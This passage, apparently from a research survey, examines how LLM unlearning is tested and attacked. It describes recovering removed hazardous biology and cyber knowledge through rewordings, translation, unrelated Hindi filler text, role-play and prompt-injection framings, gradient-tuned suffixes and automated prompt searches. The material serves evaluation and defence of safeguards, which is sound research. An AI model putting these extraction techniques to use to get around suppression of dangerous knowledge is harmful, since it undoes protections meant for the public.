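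Łucki and colleagues also acknowledge the narrower threat model, but argue that internal tests show whether the knowledge is still in the weights. They point out that black-box tests had recovered at most a moderate amount of the knowledge from RMU, while their own methods recovered nearly all of it.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, say that nobody should be able to recover unlearned information through fine-tuning, probing or any other strategy. But their evaluation is black-box, so it can't show that a method meets this standard.

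Whether the white-box test is fair depends on what the developer claims. An attack on the activations can refute the claim that the model no longer has the knowledge, but not the weaker claim that customers of a hosted service can't get the answer. Li and colleagues also made the stronger claim, writing that unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge even after a jailbreak. They trained probes on the activations because they held that question-and-answer accuracy can't establish full removal. Jang and colleagues did the same despite declaring a black-box attacker. Developers who have used an internal test as evidence of success can't easily object to such tests in principle.

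Even the provider of a purely hosted service has some reason to care about white-box results, because a single clever prompt may be enough to extract knowledge that remains in the weights, as the text prefix found by Łucki and colleagues suggests. But a successful white-box attack doesn't show how hard that prompt would be to find without the weights, so it shouldn't be reported as the service's leak rate.

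### Filters in front of an unchanged model

The same disagreement is sharper for Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (ECO), a method that Liu and colleagues introduced, because it leaves the model unchanged. A separate classifier checks whether each prompt concerns the forbidden topic. If it does, the software adds noise to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input, and the model answers a garbled version of the question. Liu and colleagues applied the method to 100 models with up to 236 billion weights.

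They aim for what they call weak unlearning, which concerns outputs only. For any chosen non-negative score m, such as accuracy, they want

E[m(output of ECO)] / E[m(output of the reference model)] ≈ 1

where E is the average over prompts. That is why they add noise instead of returning a stock refusal. A model that had never heard of the Orrin Bay ferry would probably guess a name, not recite a fixed apology.

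Łucki and colleagues acknowledge ECO's excellent WMDP results but don't count it as unlearning, because it leaves the original weights, and any knowledge in them, unchanged. In their view, the classifier works like any safety filter, and the noise merely disguises the refusal. ECO also shifts the job of resisting attacks to a smaller model, the classifier. They suggest ways an attacker might get a prompt past it but didn't test them.

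Thaker and colleagues provide the best defence of filters. They argue that someone who can reach a model only through an API sees only its outputs, so controlling the outputs can be enough. They add that fine-tuning methods are also brittle, and that nobody has conclusively shown that they prevent recovery better than filters do. On TOFU, a filter that looked for the forgotten authors' names blocked 92 to 100 per cent of the forget-set questions, depending on the size of the forget set, and let through every correct answer on the retain set.

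Thaker and colleagues make a fair case for using filters, but their result is weak evidence that filters resist attack, because they assume an "honest but curious" user who asks ordinary questions and never tries to defeat the filter. The result also suggests the benchmark is weak, since a name search that removes nothing from the model can score so well on it. They call for tests that better distinguish filters from fine-tuning.

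ECO and RMU have more in common than this dispute suggests. Łucki and colleagues describe RMU as scrambling the model's activations once it detects a hazardous concept, much as ECO does to the prompt. In practice, they differ in that RMU's detector is built into the weights, while ECO's is a separate classifier. Someone who downloads the model can run it without that classifier and then has no defense to overcome. A filter can therefore support a claim about a service, but not a claim that knowledge has been removed from the model.

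### What changes when the weights are public

Publishing the weights gives everyone every level of access in the table. The developer can't add a missing safeguard to copies that people have already downloaded. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their early method, CUT, doesn't stop people from getting open models to relearn hazardous information.

Some of these people may undo the unlearning by accident. Users often compress a model by rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *FIT to Forget* (2026) gives the example of a weight that was 2.301235 in the original model and 2.412567 after unlearning. Rounding to four bits turns both into 2.2858, so the change disappears. Because unlearning typically alters weights only slightly, rounding can restore much of the removed information.

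*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* finds that most published evaluations assume a black-box attacker, and says this understates the threat in most real deployments. That is certainly true for downloadable models, but less clear for services whose owners keep the weights private. Barez and colleagues recommend audits at several levels of access, which would let a developer see at which levels its claim of knowledge removal holds.

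Researchers have proposed safeguards meant to survive direct fine-tuning of open weights, but Qi, Wei and colleagues urged caution in 2025 about claims that they do. For an open release, the relevant result is how much retraining the model withstood, and on what data. A company that hosts a model but may later publish its weights needs that result first, because it can't take the weights back.

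## Rewording, translating and disguising the question

The simplest attacks need only a chat window. A tester writes a list of ways to ask for the same fact, puts each one to the unlearned model, and checks whether any of them recovers the fact. The list doesn't depend on the model's replies, so anyone can run the same test on any model.

### Why forgetting can follow the wording

Unlearning uses training examples, each of which has a form as well as content. Suppose the forget set consists of plain English questions about Orrin Bay, each paired with the reply "I don't know". Training on it could weaken the link between the village and the *Marigold*. It could also make the model say "I don't know" to any plain English question about Orrin Bay without weakening that link. Both changes give the same score on the forget set, so the training does not favour weakening the link.

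In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, researchers trained a model to refuse questions about facts concerning 200 famous people, then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell in three formats. It fell by 58 per cent on direct questions, 34 per cent on fill-in-the-blank sentences, and only 5 per cent on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent on ordinary prose cut it by 49 per cent on fill-in-the-blank sentences but only 20 per cent on multiple-choice questions. They suggest that this is because gradient ascent makes particular tokens unlikely. The model becomes less likely to write "1947" as Stephen King's year of birth, but the answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter, which no training example made less likely.

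These percentages aren't quite comparable, because a model without the relevant knowledge still assigns about a quarter of the probability to the right letter. If the original model assigned it 70 per cent, complete forgetting would be a fall of 64 per cent, not 100. But that limit doesn't come close to explaining a fall of only 5 per cent.

Writing a question in a different script can be enough to recover an unlearned answer. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, unlearned some of TOFU's invented facts using Hindi questions spelled in Latin letters. For one such question, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. For the same question in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. The two versions have the same words in the same order and differ only in the tokens the model receives.

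### The usual rewordings

Most published lists draw on the same few kinds of change.

| Change to the question | What a recovered answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase: different grammar or word order | The suppression follows the sentences used in unlearning |
| Genre: the question as a poem or a dialogue | It follows the usual look of an exam question |
| Vocabulary: plain words instead of technical terms, or letters that stand for them | Jargon sets it off |
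| Irrelevant text before the question | It depends on how the prompt opens |
| Role-play or another jailbreak framing | The model was declining to answer |
| Translation into another language or script | It follows the language of the forget set |

Skow and colleagues tried 25 kinds of paraphrase, and a small grammatical change, replacing modal verbs (words like "can" and "might"), left the answers most accessible in all three model families they used.

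Testers usually have another language model write the rewordings, and it can make mistakes. A question rewritten as a poem may lose a detail, or one without its technical terms may have two correct answers among its four options. The unlearned model will then do badly for a reason unrelated to forgetting. Testers can catch this by giving the rewritten questions to the original model too, because its score will also drop.

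### An early black-box study

Rewording was already a known attack when Doshi and Stickland wrote *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, but they tried far more kinds of it than a typical unlearning paper. They applied two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU, to each of two chat models, Zephyr (7 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion), to remove either general biology knowledge or the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests. LLMU combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless text. They then tried 15 kinds of rewording, including translation into 11 languages, as well as prompts that contained example questions.

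The most striking results came from translating WMDP questions for the Llama model unlearned with LLMU. The last column of the table is the first column divided by the second.

| Questions | Correct, out of all questions (%) | Correct, out of those answered with a letter (%) | Answered with a letter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, English | 3.0 | 59.4 | about 5 |
| Biology, Hindi | 37.4 | 48.6 | about 77 |
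| Cybersecurity, English | 1.0 | 51.4 | about 2 |
| Cybersecurity, Farsi | 17.8 | 46.8 | about 38 |

The English scores are far too low to be explained by ignorance. A model that guessed would get about 25 per cent, but this one got 3 per cent because it hardly ever replied with a letter. The researchers generally adjusted each method until accuracy fell below 20 per cent, which favours models that fail to give valid answers.

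The paper reports the Hindi result as a rise of over 1,100 per cent. Most of that rise comes from the model answering more questions, since its accuracy on the ones it answered fell. The result is still good evidence of retained knowledge, because 49 per cent is well above chance and the answers cover most of the benchmark. On the Farsi questions it answered, the model did about as well as the original model did in English, although its overall Farsi score of 17.8 per cent looks worse than guessing. The questions it answered may have been the easier ones.

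RMU was more resistant. On Llama, Doshi and Stickland found no prompt that raised accuracy to 35 per cent, their threshold for useful output, on the WMDP questions the model answered. On Zephyr, the highest biology score with RMU was 27 per cent, from a prompt with example questions rather than a rewording.

### Eight methods and a passage of Hindi

In 2025, Jang and colleagues reused most of this list to test eight unlearning methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. They used the WMDP biology questions, and checked for damage with tinyMMLU, a set of 100 general questions.

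The original Zephyr model scored 66.5 per cent on the biology questions, and the version unlearned with ELM scored about 30 per cent. When the researchers put a passage of Hindi before each English question, the ELM model scored 57.3 per cent, recovering about three-quarters of the lost score. The passage was placeholder text for page layouts and contained no biology, so it can't have supplied the answers.

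Filler in English or Latin also raised the score, but only to about 39 per cent. Translating the question itself into Hindi didn't help. The Hindi filler worked on every ELM model tested, with scores between 47 and 59 per cent when the most probable letter counted as the answer.

Jang and colleagues don't know why the Hindi text works, but they suggest that unusual token patterns may disrupt the suppression. Length could matter as much as language, because Hindi text usually breaks into more tokens than English and the experiment didn't vary length and language separately.

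Scores for the other seven methods barely changed. The next table gives results for all eight on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's answer is again taken to be its most probable letter, so guessing scores 25 per cent. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, and RMU+LAT adds adversarial training to RMU. The table also includes PullBack & proJect (PB&J), Representation Rerouting (RR), Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) and Representation Noising (RepNoise).

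| Method | Plain question (%) | With Hindi filler (%) | Best other rewording (%) | tinyMMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5 | 54.7 | 38.7 | 58.1 |
| PB&J | 32.3 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 61.2 |
| RR | 32.4 | 32.3 | 32.7 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 27.3 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| RMU+LAT | 30.0 | 27.7 | 31.7 | 50.1 |
| TAR | 27.1 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 49.6 |
| GradDiff | 27.4 | 24.8 | 28.8 | 45.6 |
| RepNoise | 25.3 | 24.7 | 26.8 | 37.2 |

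Only ELM gains more than four points. With 1,273 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, and picking the best of nine rewordings can add about two more points by luck. Chance could therefore explain most of the small gains in the table.

Some of the low scores are also weak evidence that knowledge was removed. RepNoise resisted every rewording, but it also did badly on general questions, so its resistance may come from damage to the model. Jang and colleagues make the same point about TAR, GradDiff and RMU+LAT. The results for PB&J and RR are stronger evidence of removal, because these methods resisted the rewordings without losing much general ability.

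### Wrong answers and missing answers

After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr gave a valid answer letter in only 37 per cent of its replies to the plain biology questions, compared with over 90 per cent after ELM. To find out whether the model still had knowledge that its invalid replies did not show, Jang and colleagues looked at the most probable letter in each case.

Where RMU had given no valid letter, the most probable one was right 25 per cent of the time, which is exactly what guessing would give. Where it had given a valid letter, it was right 39 per cent of the time. Together these account for its overall score:

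0.37 × 39 + 0.63 × 25 ≈ 30 per cent

So RMU's broken answer format was not hiding correct letters. Any knowledge the model showed was on questions it could still answer properly. This may be because those questions contained less of the vocabulary that triggers RMU's scrambling of the activations, but these figures are not enough to confirm it.

A scoring rule can create an apparent recovery. In one Hindi translation of the questions, the share of valid replies rose from 37 to 52 per cent. A tester who marked every invalid reply as wrong would see accuracy rise from 14 to 18 per cent, but accuracy measured by letter probabilities stayed at 30 per cent. Testers should therefore report how often the model gave a valid answer, and how accurate it was when it did, alongside any overall accuracy figure.

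Jang and colleagues describe RMU as robust knowledge removal, but their evidence supports only the narrower claim that RMU resists this list of prompts. Łucki and colleagues found that retraining an RMU model on ten unrelated examples brings back most of the lost accuracy.

### Role-play and other disguises

A jailbreak prompt is designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. It may ask the model to play a character without restrictions, claim that the request is part of an official audit, or order the model to comply. These prompts target refusal, so they should recover nothing from a model that lacks the knowledge. They are most useful against methods that train the model to refuse.

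Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, introduced NSRU, a method that trains the model to give a prepared safe reply and penalises the original answer. They tested it with three jailbreak framings. Accuracy on WMDP biology reached at most 26.6 per cent, and accuracy on cybersecurity rose from 27.2 to 29.5 per cent.

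The result is encouraging, but it comes from a weak test of jailbreaks. The researchers kept the multiple-choice format and scored the model only by comparing four letters, so it had little chance to refuse. A better test would ask for a written answer, which the model could refuse to give, and the jailbreak would then have to overcome that refusal.

Ju and colleagues also used ReLU, a set of format changes that Joshi, Saha and colleagues published in 2024. It turns TOFU questions into other tasks, such as filling a blank or finding the odd one out, for both forgotten and retained authors. After gradient ascent, the model gave the right answer a probability of zero when filling blanks about forgotten authors, but also practically zero for retained authors. It scored 26.5 per cent on multiple-choice questions about retained authors, compared with 55.8 per cent for NSRU. Without the questions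 about retained authors, the model broken by gradient ascent would have passed the test.

### Translation as a test of its own

Translation needs separate treatment from rewording because it probes the model differently and the result depends on how well the model handles the new language. Multilingual models seem to represent a sentence similarly in their middle layers whatever its language, and to produce the wording of a particular language in the layers near the end. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, compared models before and after unlearning and found that the main changes were in the later layers. If the fact survives in the shared middle layers, a question in another language may still retrieve it.

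Several studies have found that unlearning in one language mostly does not carry over to others. In *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), researchers unlearned material from the 8-billion-weight Aya-Expanse model in one language at a time, tested the model in ten, and found little effect outside the language used for unlearning. *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Choi, Min and Choo, 2024) found that English-only unlearning barely changed how well the BLOOM model predicted the same passages in other languages. That result reflects the model's ability to predict sentences more than its knowledge of their content. Before unlearning, the larger BLOOM model correctly predicted 36 per cent of the tokens in the English forget set and 37 per cent in other English test sentences, so it showed no special memory of the forget set.

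Skow and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 174 combinations of language and script. They made the model unlearn TOFU and similar material in one language until it had lost at least 95 per cent of what it had learned in that language, then tested it in the others. The table covers cases where both the question and the answer were in one of these other languages.

| Method | Average removal (%) | Languages with at least 90% removal (%) | Access left in the worst language (%) |
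|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 110.5 | 71.1 | 26.2 |
| SimNPO | 81.8 | 30.0 | 49.2 |
| RMU | 63.5 | 18.0 | 75.4 |

GradDiff's figure of over 100 per cent means that it left the model worse at giving the answers than a model that had never learned them. It blocks more answers in the other languages than RMU does, but partly because it suppresses too much.

### Comparing each language with itself

A model that is weak in Turkish will answer questions in Turkish poorly even if it hasn't unlearned anything. Xiang and colleagues taught a model TOFU's facts in English, and before any unlearning it scored 93 on English questions but only 10 to 15 on the same questions in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Someone who saw only a score of 10 in Turkish after unlearning might mistake it for successful removal.

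Skow and colleagues avoid this by comparing three models in the same language. Let p_FT be the average probability of the right answer in the model that learned the facts, p_U the probability after unlearning, and p_O the probability in a reference model that never saw them. The share of access that remains is

R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O)

Suppose the three probabilities for the Orrin Bay ferry in Welsh are 0.20, 0.14 and 0.05. R is then 0.09/0.15, or 60 per cent, even though the unlearned model's probability is only 0.14. In English the three might be 0.90, 0.09 and 0.05, which gives an R of about 5 per cent. The unlearning worked far better in English than in Welsh, although the unlearned model's probabilities in the two languages are close.

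The ratio can also make a small probability look large. Teaching the models a fact in one language raised the answer's probability by 0.82 on average in that language, but by only 0.09 when the question and answer were both in another. A large share of 0.09 is still small, so testers should report the raw figures as well. When p_FT and p_O are nearly equal, there is no gain to measure and the language can't be used as a test.

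Many published results don't include the original model's scores in the translated languages. Doshi and Stickland report no Hindi or Farsi scores for the original Llama model. Jang and colleagues' tables also omit the original model's scores on translated questions, so RMU's low scores in Bengali or Korean could mean that the model forgot the material or just that it was already weak in those languages. NSRU scored between 24.4 and 24.7 per cent on WMDP biology in Chinese, Spanish and Russian, but Ju and colleagues don't report the original model's scores in those languages.

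Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, translated TOFU into four other languages and ran into the same problem. They found that Llama 2 and Mistral have little ability in Spanish and concluded that such models make poor test beds. They also report that most methods failed to make stronger models forget across languages. But most of the methods they tried had already failed in English, so their failure in Spanish is weak evidence about the effect of translation. NPO is more informative, since it passed in English and then failed across languages. Only the researchers' own method, UNLEARN, which removes a set of directions from the weights, passed across any pair of languages.

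### The language of the answer

A model can score much higher when it answers in a different language from the question. When Xiang and colleagues asked their English-trained model questions in German, it scored 11. When they told it to answer the German questions in English, its score rose by 61 points. The model had evidently understood the questions and recalled the facts, but couldn't express the answers in German. A tester looking for retained knowledge should therefore try asking in a foreign language and requesting the answer in the language of the original training.

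Unlearning can also transfer between languages. Another of their models learned the facts in Turkish and scored only 11 on English questions, but unlearning the facts in English still cut its score on Turkish questions from 99 to 44. Each forget set covered only two authors, with 40 questions in total, but they repeated the experiment with five sets.

Skow and colleagues found the opposite weakness in RMU. Removal averaged 91 per cent when the question was in a new language and the answer in the original one, but dropped to 64 per cent when both changed. So no single pairing of languages is enough to test every method.

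Automatic scoring can also miss a leak. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) taught two models personal details of 40 invented people in five languages, then unlearned some of them in English only. One model, Qwen2, then replied almost entirely in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. Its replies often still contained the right information, but the scoring software matched words in the language of the question, so it gave them zero in the four other languages. Scores on the people Qwen2 was supposed to remember also fell to about zero, and a tester who sees this should suspect that something other than forgetting has happened. The researchers recommend using a judge that can compare meanings across languages, such as another language model.

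### Which languages to try

The language in which the model first learned a fact matters most, and English is not always a good substitute. In *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, Lu and Koehn (2024) added false details to 100 news stories, translated the stories into eight languages, and trained a separate version of Llama 3 on each language, including English. They asked the models about the false details. A model trained only on the true stories almost never produced those details, so the questions weren't prompting them.

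When the false stories were in English, unlearning in English removed 94 per cent of the false answers across all languages. When the stories were in another language, it removed 90 per cent of the false answers to English questions but only 55 per cent of those in the stories' own language, and further training didn't help. A tester who checked only in English would have overestimated how much had been removed. Unlearning in 20 unrelated languages raised the number of false answers by 30 per cent in English and by 117 per cent in languages with little training text. Using a mixture of English and the stories' own language removed nearly all the false answers.

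It is hard to predict which languages, other than the original, will show a leak. Xiang and colleagues found the strongest transfer between languages that share both a script and a family, such as English and German. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, grammatical similarity best predicted transfer, but the correlation was only 0.35 to 0.40, which accounts for at most 16 per cent of the variation. Skow and colleagues' list of the most resistant languages consists mainly of ones with little training text, but also includes Russian and Chinese. A sensible short list for testing would include the original language, English, a close relative, and several languages in other scripts that the original model handles well enough to test.

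### How far a fixed list can be trusted

A clear recovery in score is enough to show that a model has kept knowledge, whatever the theory behind the removal method. For example, if a passage with no biology in it raises a biology score from 30 to 57 per cent, the model must have retained much of the knowledge. The tests also take few resources to run, and they allow a fair comparison between methods because every model gets the same prompts.

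A pass is much weaker evidence, because it can depend on whether the test includes one particular prompt. Jang and colleagues tried 17 rewordings and translations on ELM's Zephyr model. Scored by letter probabilities, the model averaged 33 per cent, barely above its 30 per cent on plain questions. Its highest score, 57 per cent, came from the Hindi filler passage, and the next highest was 40. A tester who left that passage out, or reported only the average, would have missed most of the retained knowledge.

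A longer list of rewordings helps, but nobody can cover every combination. Skow and colleagues' 174 languages and scripts and 25 kinds of paraphrase give 4,350 pairings, even without filler or role-play. Developers can also train a model against the wordings on a public list, and the model may then pass without having lost any more of the knowledge.

The biggest weakness of these prompts is that they aren't designed for the model being tested. The RMU model hardly responded to filler in English, Latin or Hindi, but it did respond to a passage that Łucki and colleagues tuned against it with gradients.

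## Searching automatically for prompts that recover an answer

Unlike a fixed list of prompts, an automated search uses the tested model's replies to decide what to try next, so it can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test for.

### How the search works

A search of this kind typically uses two language models besides the unlearned one being tested. The first writes new versions of a question, and the unlearned model answers them. The second, called the judge, compares each reply with the true answer and gives it a leakage score from 0 to 1. The software keeps the versions whose replies scored highest, has the first model write variations on them, and repeats the cycle until a reply counts as a leak or the attempts run out.

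Partial scores guide the search. Suppose one version of the question makes the model refuse to discuss the Orrin Bay ferry, and another makes it reply that the ferry shares its name with a flower. Neither reply contains "Marigold", but the second scores higher, so the search continues from the version that produced it.

Testers who have the model's weights can also run a gradient-guided search such as GCG, or optimise the prompt's embeddings (its input vectors). These embeddings don't have to match any real words.

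Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, made an early comparison of gradient-guided search with fixed questions. They used NPO to make ten versions of Llama 3, each meant to forget a different target. They then searched for short endings that would bring the knowledge back when added to a question. These endings recovered more of the knowledge than the same number of attack questions that GPT-4 had written in advance.

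Endings tuned on the original model worked almost as well as those tuned on the unlearned one. Yuan and colleagues report recovering knowledge on 55.2 per cent of questions without access to the unlearned model. But their word-overlap score rose by at most 15.25 per cent, so some of these recoveries may have been partial.

They also tested the endings on questions not used in the search, including questions about other targets. The attack was weaker on these questions but still beat the fixed questions. This is good evidence of retained knowledge, because an ending tuned on questions about one person is unlikely to contain the answers to questions about another.

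### REBEL

Rybak and colleagues start from a definition of robust forgetting: if unlearning has truly removed some knowledge, no prompt should reliably bring it out. For n questions with true answers a_i, their search, REBEL, looks for the prompts that maximise

(1/n) · Σ E[ℓ(y_i, a_i)]

Here y_i is the model's reply to the prompt for question i, ℓ is the leakage score, and E averages over the replies the model might give. The reported success rate is less demanding than this definition, because on TOFU a question counts as recovered once a single reply is scored as a leak, whether or not the same prompt would work again.

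They attacked seven unlearning methods on 400 TOFU questions, using a 1-billion-parameter model, and six on 100 WMDP biology questions, using an 8-billion-parameter model. Among the methods not covered earlier, AltPO rewards a plausible alternative answer, the two "Idk" methods train the model to say "I don't know", and UNDIAL trains it to copy its own predictions after lowering the probability of the words to be forgotten. The table gives the percentage of questions recovered, and a dash marks a method they didn't test.

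| Method | TOFU, plain question | TOFU, search | WMDP, plain question | WMDP, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.00 | 60.00 | 22 | 33 |
| NPO | 4.75 | 36.25 | 25 | 60 |
| AltPO | 1.50 | 30.00 | – | – |
| IdkDPO | 0.00 | 22.00 | 28 | 69 |
| IdkNLL | 0.50 | 22.00 | 32 | 93 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 16.50 | – | – |
| GradDiff | 0.00 | 8.25 | 21 | 31 |
| UNDIAL | – | – | 26 | 85 |

Ordinary scores did not predict these results. NPO and SimNPO had similar accuracy on WMDP biology and relearned the material at a similar rate, yet the search recovered answers to nearly twice as many questions from NPO. On TOFU, SimNPO was less resistant to the search than NPO.

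The search could try up to 4,220 prompts per question, while the repeated-sampling baseline used 1,000 samples. For most methods, the extra attempts probably explain little of the difference in results. Going from 500 to 1,000 samples added at most one point for six of the seven TOFU methods, so two more doublings would be unlikely to raise AltPO from 13 per cent to 30. SimNPO was still gaining four points per doubling, so the extra attempts could account for about half of its rise from 45 per cent to 60.

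How a search allocates its attempts also affects how many answers it recovers. In a smaller test on SimNPO, three schedules recovered the answers to 42, 47.5 and 51 per cent of 200 questions. Most successes came in the early rounds, and the longest search gained too little to justify its extra running time.

### Eight suites of attacks on TOFU

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, adapted REBEL's search to four unlearned versions of a Llama model with 3 billion weights. They used TOFU's 1 per cent forget split, which contains 40 questions about two invented authors. Their eight suites of prompts fall into four categories:

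- **Role-play:** one suite that asks the model to take on a persona.
- **Prompt injection:** two suites, one that claims special authority and one that imitates system instructions.
- **Rephrasing:** four suites of direct, hypothetical, multiple-choice and step-by-step questions.
- **Knowledge routing:** one suite that asks the model to complete an unfinished passage.

An attack counted as successful if the judge, a model fine-tuned on TOFU, gave the reply a leakage score above 0.2. The table's "forget quality" is the p-value from TOFU's comparison with a reference model.

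| Method | Forget quality | Average success (%) | Weakest suite (%) | Strongest suite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 47.5 | 87.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 70.0 | 95.0 |

The multiple-choice suite was the weakest against every method. Prompt injection was the strongest category overall, at about 87 per cent. These differences are hard to interpret because rewriting seems to have blurred the categories. For example, one published prompt from the multiple-choice suite offers no choices.

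Gupta and colleagues correctly conclude that a good forget-quality score doesn't establish resistance to attack, but their experiment doesn't show that the attacks caused the leaks. Forget quality isn't a count of right answers, so a model can score 0.999 and still answer plain questions correctly. They report no success rate for plain English questions under the same judge. The closest comparison is the direct suite, which succeeded 77.5 to 82.5 per cent of the time. The one published example from that suite does little more than ask for a full, factual answer.

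They also asked the models the plain questions in seven other languages and found leaks in only 2.95 per cent of replies. But they counted leaks by word overlap instead of with the judge, so the change in scoring may explain much of the difference.

The comparison figure of 87.5 per cent, for "the unprotected base model", is also ambiguous. The phrase presumably refers to the model trained on all of TOFU, but elsewhere the paper uses "base" for Llama as released, which had not been trained on these authors. If the figure is for that model, the success rate doesn't measure knowledge of them.

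### When the search already has the answer

A judge needs the true answer to recognise a leak, but REBEL also gives the answer to the model that writes the prompts, which doesn't need it. REBEL's instructions for TOFU tell that model not to put the answer in the prompt, but the published examples show that it sometimes does.

One example concerns an invented author who grew up in Karachi. The unlearned model named Karachi in reply to the plain question, but the judge scored the reply only 0.20 and didn't count it. Both later prompts mentioned Karachi, and the reply to the second counted as a success, with a score of 0.95. Rybak and colleagues present this as evidence that the search can make up for a judge that scores too low. But the model had leaked the city before the search began, so counting this as a recovery by the search understates the plain-question rate.

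The multiple-choice version has a more serious problem, because its instructions don't forbid including the answer and sometimes tell the prompt writer to add keywords that fit only the correct option. A model with no knowledge of biology could then pick the right letter by matching words. At least one rewritten question is also about a different effect from the original, so the stored letter may no longer be correct. These problems add to the lucky guesses that may already inflate the 93 per cent for IdkNLL.

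None of the ten prompts that Gupta and colleagues published in full inserts the answer into the question. Withholding the answer from the prompt writer is a simple way to guard against this, but testing the finished prompts on new questions, as Yuan and colleagues did, is a stronger precaution. Many other kinds of attack can also supply the answer they are meant to recover.

### More attempts, more chances for the judge to be wrong

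Rybak and colleagues checked their judge by hand and found no false positives among replies that scored 0.95 or more. They expect its mistakes mainly to lower the success rates. But a long search gives a judge thousands of chances to accept a wrong reply. If it did so once in 10,000 times, and its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false success in a full search would be

1 − 0.9999^4220 ≈ 34 per cent

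A hand check of a few hundred replies couldn't detect an error rate that low. This is only an illustration, since real mistakes won't be independent. But it shows why a judge that is accurate enough for one reply per question may not be accurate enough for a search.

A comparison between attacks can still be unfair when the same judge scores all of them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that judges can mistake invented replies for successes, so an attack that makes a model invent more may appear to work better. Several of REBEL's published prompts ask for fiction, which could have this effect.

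### Where to draw the line

REBEL's judge does not count replies that score around 0.80 as leaks, whereas Gupta and colleagues count any reply that scores above 0.2. On TOFU, attacks against RMU succeeded 16.5 per cent of the time in REBEL and 84.3 per cent in Gupta and colleagues' study. SimNPO leaked most in one study and RMU in the other. The studies also used different model sizes and forget sets, so the threshold may not be the only cause of these differences.

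Gupta and colleagues had one person check ten replies without seeing the scores, who agreed with the judge on seven. Four of the ten scores lay within 0.015 of the threshold. One correct disclosure scored 0.190, too low to count, while a wrong answer scored 0.213 and was counted. The researchers chose the ten replies to cover a range of cases, so seven out of ten is not an estimate of the judge's accuracy.

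Moving the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because no threshold gets all ten replies right. One model replied that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when the stored answer was a florist and a game developer. The judge gave this wrong reply a score of 0.739, higher than the 0.41 to 0.65 it gave three replies that the checker marked as clear leaks.

They found a correlation of 0.924 between their judge's scores and word overlap with the true answers, and cited it as further support for the judge. This is weak support on TOFU, because a wrong answer often repeats most of the right sentence. Reisizadeh and colleagues avoided word overlap on TOFU because it gave high scores to factually wrong replies.

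Jailbreak research has similar difficulties. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests succeeded 100 per cent of the time when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 50 per cent of the time under a stricter judge. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. Testers should therefore report success rates at several thresholds and several numbers of attempts.

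### Running the same search on a reference model

Neither REBEL nor *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* includes a search on a model that never saw the forget set. The best indication of what such a search might find comes from *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, in which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a model on TOFU without the forget set and asked it the plain questions once. Their judge found leaks in 23.75 per cent of the replies, compared with 98.25 per cent for the model trained on all of TOFU.

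Some of these answers are easy to guess from the rest of TOFU. When Kim and colleagues asked the reference model about one forgotten author's gender identity, it correctly replied that the author was part of the LGBTQ+ community. One of REBEL's published successes against RMU recovers the same fact about a different invented author. Another recovers the South Asian setting of novels by a writer called Rajeev Majumdar, which a model could guess from the name.

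Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran the reference test for optimised embeddings. Extracting a TOFU answer from Llama 2 took an average of 3.07 added vectors when the model had not been trained on TOFU, 2.95 when it had, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning, depending on which of seven methods was used. None of the differences was statistically significant. The technique could also make a model produce more than 400 random characters. Because it can extract any text from any of these models, its success is not evidence that a model retained the text.

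Searches for ordinary text prompts are less powerful, but they need the same control. The search should start from scratch on the reference model, because prompts tuned to one model may not suit another, and it should use the same number of attempts.

Even a low leak rate can be strong evidence that knowledge remains if a reference model leaks much less. Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the TOFU questions without the authors' names. The model that had learned everything leaked on 15.6 per cent of these questions, the RMU model on 14.55 per cent, and the reference model on 3.6 per cent, so RMU had barely reduced this kind of leak. The NPO model leaked on 3.15 per cent, slightly less than the reference model, but NPO had also halved the model's score on the material it was supposed to keep.

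## Telling retained knowledge from knowledge the tester supplies

Some of REBEL's prompts contained the answers they were meant to recover. A careful reader can spot a supplied answer in an ordinary sentence, but not in a string of optimised tokens or in the effects of a few hundred training steps. A cue here is anything the tester adds, either to the prompt or through further training. In each case, a correct answer counts against the unlearning method only if the cue neither contained nor implied the answer. If the cue supplied the knowledge, the tester has re-taught the model, and the correct answer doesn't show whether the model had retained that knowledge.

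### How much different cues reveal

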